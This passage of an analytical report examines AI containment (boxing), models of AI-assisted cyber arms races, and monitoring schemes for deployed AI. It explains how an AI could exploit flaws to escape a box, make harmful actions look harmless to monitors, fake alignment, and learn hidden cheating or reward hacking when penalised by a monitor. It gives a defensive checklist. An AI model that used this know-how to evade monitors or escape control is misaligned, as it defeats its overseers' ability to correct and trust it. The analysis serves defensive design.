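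Channels that the task doesn't need are the exception, because removing them takes away nothing useful and the developer has no reason to restore them later. A developer should therefore choose the task first and then ask which channels it needs, instead of starting with a fully connected AI and blocking whatever seems dangerous.

### Whether the flaws run out

Boxes depend largely on software, and software has flaws. Whether developers can finish fixing them depends on whether the software keeps changing. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and its developers find and fix a tenth of the remaining ones each month. If nobody adds new code, 28 are left after a year and fewer than one after 44 months. If new features bring five new flaws a month, the number settles at 50, because developers then also fix five a month.

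Even if nobody changes a program, it may still contain flaws that the people and tools that have searched it couldn't detect. If a new model can find 100 of them, the developers have to start fixing flaws again.

PHP, a programming language from the 1990s that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, still had two critical flaws after three decades of use and inspection. Its maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google.

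Finding a flaw first protects a defender only once the repair is in place. News of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. In effect, they isolated themselves and gave up some usefulness until they were safe. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks. The defenders seem to have stayed ahead that time, but we can infer little from this about how many similar flaws remain.

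A repair of this kind is a specific defence, because it stops only attacks that use that flaw. Some designs remove a whole class of flaws. For example, attackers used to break into databases by typing commands into web forms. When programmers blocked one dangerous phrase, attackers could find another. The lasting solution was to send the visitor's text to the database separately from the commands, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Where programmers do this everywhere, rephrasing no longer helps, and attackers have to look for a different kind of flaw.

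Hardware can also end the contest over a channel between a boxed AI and the outside. A fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other carries data in one direction, and the AI can't send data back along it however good at programming it becomes. This ends the contest only for that channel, and only while nobody plugs in another cable. The design also depends on the layers beneath it. In October, a website with no flaws of its own was still exposed if it ran on a flawed version of PHP.

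The PHP case also raises the question of whether every box should use the same software. If a single escape is irreversible, it is better to use one design for ten boxes and check it ten times as thoroughly than to use ten different designs. Suppose each box has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. If all ten share a design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail together. If the designs are different and independent, it is almost impossible for all ten to fail, but the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. Diversity helps a defender that can tolerate losing one box in ten. In the CRISPR experiments, for example, a mixture of different immune clones stopped a virus that could beat almost any one of them.

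### Two models of a cyber arms race

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask where a contest between AI-assisted attackers and defenders ends, and they give different answers. In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, better AI helps an attacker in two ways. It makes attacks more potent, and it makes existing defences less effective. The chance of a breach is

$$q = \frac{q_0 h}{q_0 h + (1-q_0)(1+D)}$$

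where $q_0$ is the chance before either side uses AI, $h$ is the factor by which AI multiplies the attacker's potency, and $D$ is the strength of the AI defence. If $q_0 = 0.1$ and $D = 9$, the chance is 1.1 per cent while the attacker has no AI. Doubling the attacker's potency raises it to 2.2 per cent. If the attacker's AI also wears the defence down to $D = 3$, it rises to 5.3 per cent. The more a defender has built, the more there is to wear down, so investment in defence can encourage investment in attack.

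Bono shows that this contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that attacks bring diminishing returns and defences don't wear down too quickly. If the contest has only one equilibrium, both sides approach it from any starting point. That equilibrium can be bad for the defender. Where defences wear down fast, both sides end up investing heavily and the attacker's investment remains more effective.

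The number of openings matters too. Bono compares what one more unit of AI achieves for the attacker and for the defender at the start of the race. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings and spreads it evenly over $N$ openings, the ratio is

$$R_0 = k\,\frac{N}{1+\gamma(N-1)}$$

where $k$ is the ratio for a single opening, and $\gamma$ is the extent to which a warning at one opening helps to detect attacks at the others. Above 1, the attacker gains more. With $k = 0.5$ the ratio is:

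| Openings | Warnings not shared ($\gamma = 0$) | Half shared ($\gamma = 0.5$) | Fully shared ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A developer can manage many openings by sharing warnings among them, or can limit the number of openings. Limiting them is safer for a box, because a shared warning doesn't help against an attempt that succeeds before anyone notices it.

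Nagaraj and Lee assume the attacker's capability keeps growing, so a defender that relies on detection has to keep up with it forever. If keeping up at today's level costs 0.5 a year, capability grows at a rate $g$, and the defender discounts future spending at 10 per cent a year, the total cost in today's money is $0.5/(0.10-g)$. In their example, removing a dangerous ability outright has a one-time cost of 2.

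| Growth in attacker's capability | Total cost of keeping detection up to date | Cost of removing the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 5 | 2 |
| 5% a year | 10 | 2 |
| 9% a year | 50 | 2 |
| 10% a year or more | No finite amount is enough | 2 |

Nagaraj and Lee warn that the two columns represent different kinds of protection, since detection limits reversible harm and removal prevents irreversible harm. The numbers are also illustrative, and the model omits any growth in the defender's ability. Monitors that improve with the same technology would take fewer resources to keep up to date than the table suggests.

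Often a defender can only reduce an ability, not remove it. For this case, Nagaraj and Lee track the attacker's capability $a$ and the defender's accumulated prevention $P$:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\left(\mu e^{-\theta P} - \delta\right), \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = w - \xi a$$

The attacker's capability $a$ grows at a rate $\mu$ and goes out of date at a rate $\delta$. Prevention $P$ slows that growth with effectiveness $\theta$. The defender closes openings at a rate $w$, and the attacker finds new ones at a rate $\xi$ per unit of capability. With $\mu = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\theta = 1$, $w = 0.3$ and $\xi = 0.5$, the two sides balance at $a = 0.6$ and $P = 1.61$, but a small disturbance can upset the balance. If the attacker starts weak against strong prevention, its capability shrinks and the danger almost disappears. If it starts strong against weak prevention, it finds openings faster than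 the defender can close them, until no prevention is left. Halving $\xi$ doubles the capability at the balance point to 1.2.

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what stops the attacker. Bono's attacker spends resources on each improvement and gains less from each successive one, so it eventually stops investing. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker loses capability when prevention leaves it too few targets. Neither limit works well on an isolated AI, because its developer pays to improve it and wants the improvements for reasons other than escape. Its capability is therefore likely to grow regardless of how it is isolated.

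Nagaraj and Lee also show that, in that situation, if capability grows at a steady rate $g$, prevention must grow by $g/\theta$ a year to hold the danger constant. A defender can keep up that steady effort. But the defender also has to make up for the openings that the attacker finds, and their number grows along with capability. This second burden disappears only if $\xi$ is zero. A box can therefore hold against an ever more capable AI if greater capability doesn't reveal new openings in it. If it does, the developer has to work faster every year to keep the risk the same.

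### Which boxes should settle

| Box | Does a more capable AI find new openings? | Usefulness lost | Likely course |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that writes proofs, with no network, whose output goes only to a small checking program that nobody changes | Few, and they run out | Little | Stable equilibrium at a low attack success rate |
| An oracle that answers people's questions in ordinary language | Yes, because people act on the answers | Moderate | The attack success rate rises with capability |
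| A programming agent with a list of permitted addresses and a growing set of tools | Yes, with every new tool | High if the list is short | Each repair holds until the next flaw |
| A broadly useful agent whose developer would bear little of the harm from a breach | Possibly | High | The developer opens the box |

Containment in the first box should stabilize because every condition favours it. The box puts no pressure on the AI to get out, it takes away nothing the developer wants, and its few flaws are in a program small enough to check completely. The developer must still keep people from reading and acting on anything else the AI writes, or the first box becomes the second.

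Containment of an oracle that talks to people is unlikely to stabilize while the oracle's capability keeps growing. The developer cannot fix the weaknesses of the people who read its answers, and a more capable AI may give answers that they are less able to check. Allowing only questions whose answers someone can verify independently makes this box more like the first, but it rules out the questions people most wanted an oracle to answer.

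The programming agent's box resembles PHP in that its software keeps changing and stronger models keep finding flaws in it. Developers can stay ahead for long periods if they search for flaws with their best models before anyone else does. That may be enough where a breach can be reversed, but not where a single breach is final, because a developer that is ahead 95 per cent of the time is still behind for about 18 days a year.

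Replacing the model can move a box from one row to another, so a developer should test each new model against an unchanged copy of the box in a simulation. The developer should record how far each attempt gets as well as whether it succeeds, which gives it a chance to close the channel while every attempt is still failing. On Zero Energy, the number of successful attempts went from none to all of them between one generation of models and the next, so that count gave no warning. On The Last Ones, AISI also recorded how many of the 32 steps each model completed, and that number rose before any model finished.

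## Judging proposals to monitor and restrict an AI in use

Isolation suits an AI that needs few channels to the outside. If the work needs many, a developer can let the AI act and watch what it does. Under AI control, an AI does useful work while people or other models watch its actions, limit them and sometimes check them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to catch mistakes and unauthorised actions in time to trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. Developers often combine monitoring with isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing models during research and monitoring them closely once the company's own staff use them.

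The monitor is often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that such monitors commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to an investigation, followed by a human response.

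### Why a monitor is not a wall

An AI without permission to delete a file cannot delete it, however harmless the attempt looks. A monitor, by contrast, has to distinguish harmful actions from useful ones. It therefore flags some useful actions and misses some harmful ones, just as a reed warbler rejects some of its own eggs and accepts some cuckoo eggs.

False alarms are a serious problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it raises about 100 false alarms and one real one. Blocking everything it flags is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than 111 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Being caught also seldom ends the contest for an AI in use, though it can for one confined to a box, because a developer can't shut the AI down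 at every alarm. The AI may therefore get many more attempts.

Attackers can also make harmful actions look harmless to the monitor. Suppose the monitor gives each action a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless and harmful actions each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens as the scores of harmful actions move closer to those of harmless ones.

| Gap between the average scores | Harmful actions caught if 1% of harmless ones trigger an alarm | False-alarm rate needed to catch 75% |
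|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1% |
| 2 | 37% | 9% |
| 1 | 9% | 37% |
| 0 | 1% | 75% |

As the attacker improves and the gap narrows, the developer has to accept more missed attacks or block more useful work, even if nobody changes the monitor.

Matching doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) draws an analogy between matching and camouflage, which spreads among prey because predators eat the animals they can see. The paper leaves open how this would work in any particular model.

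Some birds lay eggs with distinctive markings, which makes the eggs harder for cuckoos to mimic. A developer could similarly require an AI's routine work to follow a fixed format, so that anything unusual stands out.

### How large a penalty should be

A monitor can affect which AIs people keep as well as which actions they block. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model what spreads when people restrict the AIs they judge to be misbehaving. People select the AIs in this model, so the result doesn't depend on AIs evolving as wild animals do.

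The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and an instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. A self-directed instance puts all its resources into replication and has $m$ offspring. An aligned instance gives up a share $c$ of its resources to provide a service to people. "Self-directed" and "aligned" describe what an instance does, whatever its goals are.

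When people judge an instance to be self-directed, they cut its number of offspring by a share $\pi$. If they never misjudged, self-directed instances would have $m(1-\pi)$ offspring and aligned ones $m(1-c)$, so alignment would spread whenever $\pi > c$.

Lo and Zhao then assume that people misjudge each kind of instance with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. They leave out failures that affect many instances at once and any reward for good behaviour. Four types compete, and each passes its behaviour on to its offspring.

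| Type | Behaviour | Offspring, divided by $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Works only for its own replication | $1-(1-\varepsilon)\pi$ |
| Compliant | Provides the service | $(1-c)(1-\varepsilon\pi)$ |
| Display | Stays self-directed but spends $c_D$ on appearing aligned | $1-c_D$ |
| Escape | Spends $c_E$ on replicating where people have no control | $1-c_E$ |

Compliant instances outgrow self-directed ones if the penalty is above

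$$\pi_L = \frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}$$

and outgrow both display and escape if it is below

$$\pi_U = \frac{\min(c_D, c_E)-c}{\varepsilon(1-c)}$$

In their example, compliance reduces an instance's offspring by 10% before any penalty, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Compliant instances have the most offspring only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. At a penalty of 0.3, compliant instances have 0.873 times $m$ offspring and display instances have 0.850 times $m$. At 0.9, compliant instances fall to 0.819 times $m$, while display instances stay at 0.850 because they never incur the penalty.

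Changing the error rate in this example shows how much depends on accuracy:

| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Penalties that favour compliance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Anything above 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| 0.30 | None |

Only false alarms limit how heavy a penalty should be. A heavier penalty hurts compliant instances that people misjudge, but doesn't affect those that avoid judgement. If people never misjudged compliant instances, a penalty could be as heavy as they liked, provided complying was easier for the AI than faking compliance or escaping. If faking compliance is easier than complying, no penalty works, however accurate the evaluation. A developer should therefore find out how hard it is to look good without being good before deciding on a penalty.

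The model probably overstates how well display works, because it assumes that display instances fool the evaluation every time, at a fixed loss of payoff. If people caught display instances at least as often as they wrongly penalised compliant ones, a heavier penalty would no longer favour display.

Selection in the model is also slow. At a penalty of 0.9, the ratio of display to compliance grows by less than 4 per cent per cycle. If there were one display instance for every 99 compliant ones at the start, display would take about 124 cycles to become as common as compliance. Lo and Zhao assume cycles of three months to a year, so that would be 31 to 124 years. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and the direction of change is more useful here than the timing.

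### What happens when control ends

Compliance spreads under control because of the penalty. When people lift the restrictions, the mix of types moves towards whatever the remaining conditions favour, regardless of the mix that control produced. If people treat all instances alike from then on, a fully aligned type still bears its cost $c$ and gets nothing in return. Its numbers relative to the self-directed type shrink by a factor of $1-c$ in each normal cycle. With $c = 0.05$, after 50 cycles the ratio has fallen to

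$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

of what it was. A population that began with 99 aligned instances for each self-directed one would then still be 88 per cent aligned, but after 100 cycles it would be only 37 per cent aligned.

A developer who checked soon after lifting restrictions might therefore see almost no change. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, the average aligned share was at least 0.87 over the first 50 cycles in all three cases, but it later fell towards 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. It typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come within 0.05 of those values.

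Rewards can keep alignment going after penalties stop. If people give a reward $B$, measured as a share of an instance's normal yield, and pick the right instances with probability $s$, full alignment is favoured when

$$(2s-1)B \ge c$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. It should be in place before control ends, because otherwise the share of aligned types falls and may take a long time to recover.

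### Whether verdicts feed into training

Training can teach a model to avoid a monitor much faster than selection among models can. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyses a model that earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way the monitor detects less often, or report that the task is impossible. The developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating.

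Let $d_o$ and $d_h$ be the chances of detecting open and hidden cheating, $k$ the cost of any cheating and $h$ the extra cost of hiding it. Hidden cheating pays better than open cheating when

$$d_o - d_h > h$$

If the task has no honest solution, hidden cheating also pays better than giving up unless

$$d_h > 1-h-k$$

In Hochberg's example, the monitor detects 90 per cent of open cheating and 10 per cent of hidden cheating, with $k = 0.01$ and $h = 0.02$. Open cheating then earns 0.09 on average and hidden cheating earns 0.87. Honest work earns 0.95 on a task the model can solve and nothing on one it cannot. The penalty therefore restores honest work when the model is confident of success, but hidden cheating earns the most once the model puts the chance that a task is impossible above about 8 per cent. The monitor would have to detect more than 97 per cent of hidden cheating to eliminate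 it on impossible tasks.

Tasks that a model cannot solve may be common. Hochberg notes that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one benchmark the company used in 2026.

Adding a fine has the same weakness as the heavy penalties in Lo and Zhao's model. In Hochberg's example, the fine would have to be more than 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times if the monitor also flags 5 per cent of honest attempts. If the monitor flags hidden cheating no more often than honest work, no fine is large enough.

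Hochberg compares nine experiments and finds that in three, penalising or eliminating detected misbehaviour made the misbehaviour harder to detect but did not remove it. In the other six, the outcome depended on conditions such as the monitor's accuracy and the length of training.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs on coding tasks, all of which penalised the model when a detector flagged it as deceptive. The final detector score was low in 119 runs, but in 75 of these the model's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher on a visible test than on the full set of tests. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) likewise reports that the detector score was at its minimum while the model was still cheating in every run.

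But this behaviour was less common in runs with heavier penalties. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 46 of the 86 runs with the lightest penalty, 13 of the 90 with the heaviest, and 21 of 29 additional runs with no penalty. Penalties may therefore reduce misbehaviour overall while making the detector's score a poor measure of what remains.

OpenAI leaves the rewards of flagged samples unchanged so that models don't learn to evade its monitors, but cheating then still earns as much reward as before. Hochberg's first recommendation is to repair the task so that cheating earns no reward, whether or not it is detected, which removes any advantage in hiding it.

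Developers can also reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, if they check some of the reports. In Hochberg's example, the reward must exceed 0.87, the average return from hidden cheating. When simulated networks got this reward and the penalty at the same time, hidden cheating still prevailed in 50 of 100 runs, but rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

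### Checks kept out of training

A developer can keep one monitor out of training, so that the model gets no reward for evading it, and then compare that monitor's outputs with those of the monitor used in training.

In Hochberg's example, the share of attempts flagged by the training monitor falls from 29 to 3 per cent after the penalty, while the share flagged by the separate monitor falls only from 30 to 18 per cent. The training monitor's results alone would suggest that the penalty worked. To detect the difference four times out of five, the developer needs about 48 attempts if the separate monitor catches 60 per cent of hidden cheating, and about 175 if it catches 30 per cent. The comparison fails if cheating that evades one monitor also evades the other, so the separate monitor should use different evidence.

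Even if a developer never trains on such a monitor, using it to choose which models to release can leave it unable to detect misbehaviour in those models. Suppose 80 per cent of candidate models misbehave in secret, and the monitor can recognise 60 per cent of those. If the developer releases only models that pass, 62 per cent of the released models still misbehave, and running the same monitor again will find none of them. The developer needs another check that it did not use to choose the models.

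### Whether the layers weaken one another

Adding monitors helps only if they miss different cases. Suppose each catches half of all hidden misbehaviour. If their misses are independent, three monitors together catch 88 per cent and ten catch 99.9 per cent. If a fifth of the misbehaviour is invisible to all of them, three catch 76 per cent and no number of monitors can catch more than 80 per cent, well short of the 97 per cent needed in Hochberg's example. A monitor built from the model it watches is especially likely to share that model's blind spots.

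Good automated layers may also leave human reviewers with so few real cases that they get out of practice, which would be a form of strategy-blocking. Developers can test for this by adding simulated incidents to the reviewers' ordinary work.

Lo and Zhao model a wider version of this problem, in which people who can manage without AI are at a disadvantage until AI fails. If staying independent reduces reproduction by a fraction $c_H$ and AI fails with probability $p_H$ per human generation, selection keeps a share $p_H/c_H$ of people independent, up to a maximum of 1. The penalty people can impose on AIs is proportional to this share.

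Suppose $c_H = 0.3$, the largest possible penalty is 0.5, an AI loses 0.2 by complying, and there are 50 AI cycles per human generation. If AI fails in one cycle in 100, everyone stays independent and the penalty is 0.5. If it fails in one cycle in 500, only 32 per cent stay independent and the penalty falls to 0.16, which is less than the AI loses by complying. More reliable AI can therefore weaken control over AI. Human generations are too long for the biological version to matter much in practice, but a company can lose the skills to work without AI within a few years.

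### Whether monitors improve along with models

Each new model may look less suspicious to an old monitor. Based on pre-release tests, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

The defender can also improve by training the model further so that a monitor can interpret its reasoning more easily. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), the share of deceptive attempts that the monitor caught rose from 38.6 to 92.6 per cent after such training, counting only scenarios where the model deceived at least once both before and after it. All the scenarios involved a customer asking about a product defect, so the gain may not carry over to other work. This training also makes monitoring part of the training process, so a separate check on the model's behaviour becomes more important.

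If a new model narrows the gap between suspicion scores and a better monitor restores it, the catch rate returns to its original level. A time-shift test, which runs new models against old monitors, would show that both had improved.

### The case for continual attack

Some researchers want safety to develop through this kind of contest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, compare it with immunity, which develops through exposure to disease. Their "safe-by-coevolution" has three steps:

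1. Verify that the AI stays within a defined safety margin.
2. At each upgrade, attack the system and use the results to bring it back within the margin.
3. Repeat this for every later upgrade, so that safety keeps pace with ability.

If the AI does something the safeguards cannot handle, the developer halts it, redefines the margin and rebuilds from trusted parts.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a model trained against an attacker that kept learning was 17.33 per cent more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. An attacker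 with 40 copies of an AI searching in parallel might cancel that gain. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable in some way.

Both results concern people trying to get harmful answers out of a model. When the contained AI is the attacker, letting it practise against the monitors before it goes into use trains it to beat them. The developer can avoid this by having a separate copy carry out the attacks, using the results to improve the monitors, and deleting the copy. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which need not involve training the deployed model.

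The third step also works only if the second succeeds every time. If each upgrade has a 99 per cent chance of staying within the margin, the chance that 50 in a row do so is about 61 per cent. The reset helps only if the developer notices the failure and can reverse it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible. The comparison with immunity is weakest here, because a species can survive many deaths while its immunity improves. Continual attack is a good way to improve monitors, but actions that nobody could undo also need a firm restriction.

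### A checklist for monitoring schemes

1. Find out whether the monitor's verdicts affect rewards, or the choice of which models to keep. If they do, the model can adapt to the monitor.
2. Compare the effort of behaving well with the effort of only appearing to. If appearing is easier, change the task before raising the penalty.
3. Measure false alarms on harmless work as carefully as misses.
4. Keep at least one check out of both training and model selection, and base it on different evidence.
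5. Test each layer, including the human reviewers, with the earlier layers bypassed.
6. Run each new model against old monitors as well as the current one.
7. Block irreversible actions outright where the work allows it.
8. Decide what will reward good behaviour before lifting any restriction.

Several signs suggest that a scheme has begun to escalate:

- The training monitor flags less and less, while a separate check finds as much misbehaviour as before.
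- New models get past old monitors more often than their predecessors did, even though the current catch rate is steady.
- The developer has to accept more false alarms to catch the same share of harmful actions.
- Each repair to the monitor lasts for less time than the one before.
- Monitoring takes up a growing share of the computing power or staff time that the AI was supposed to save.
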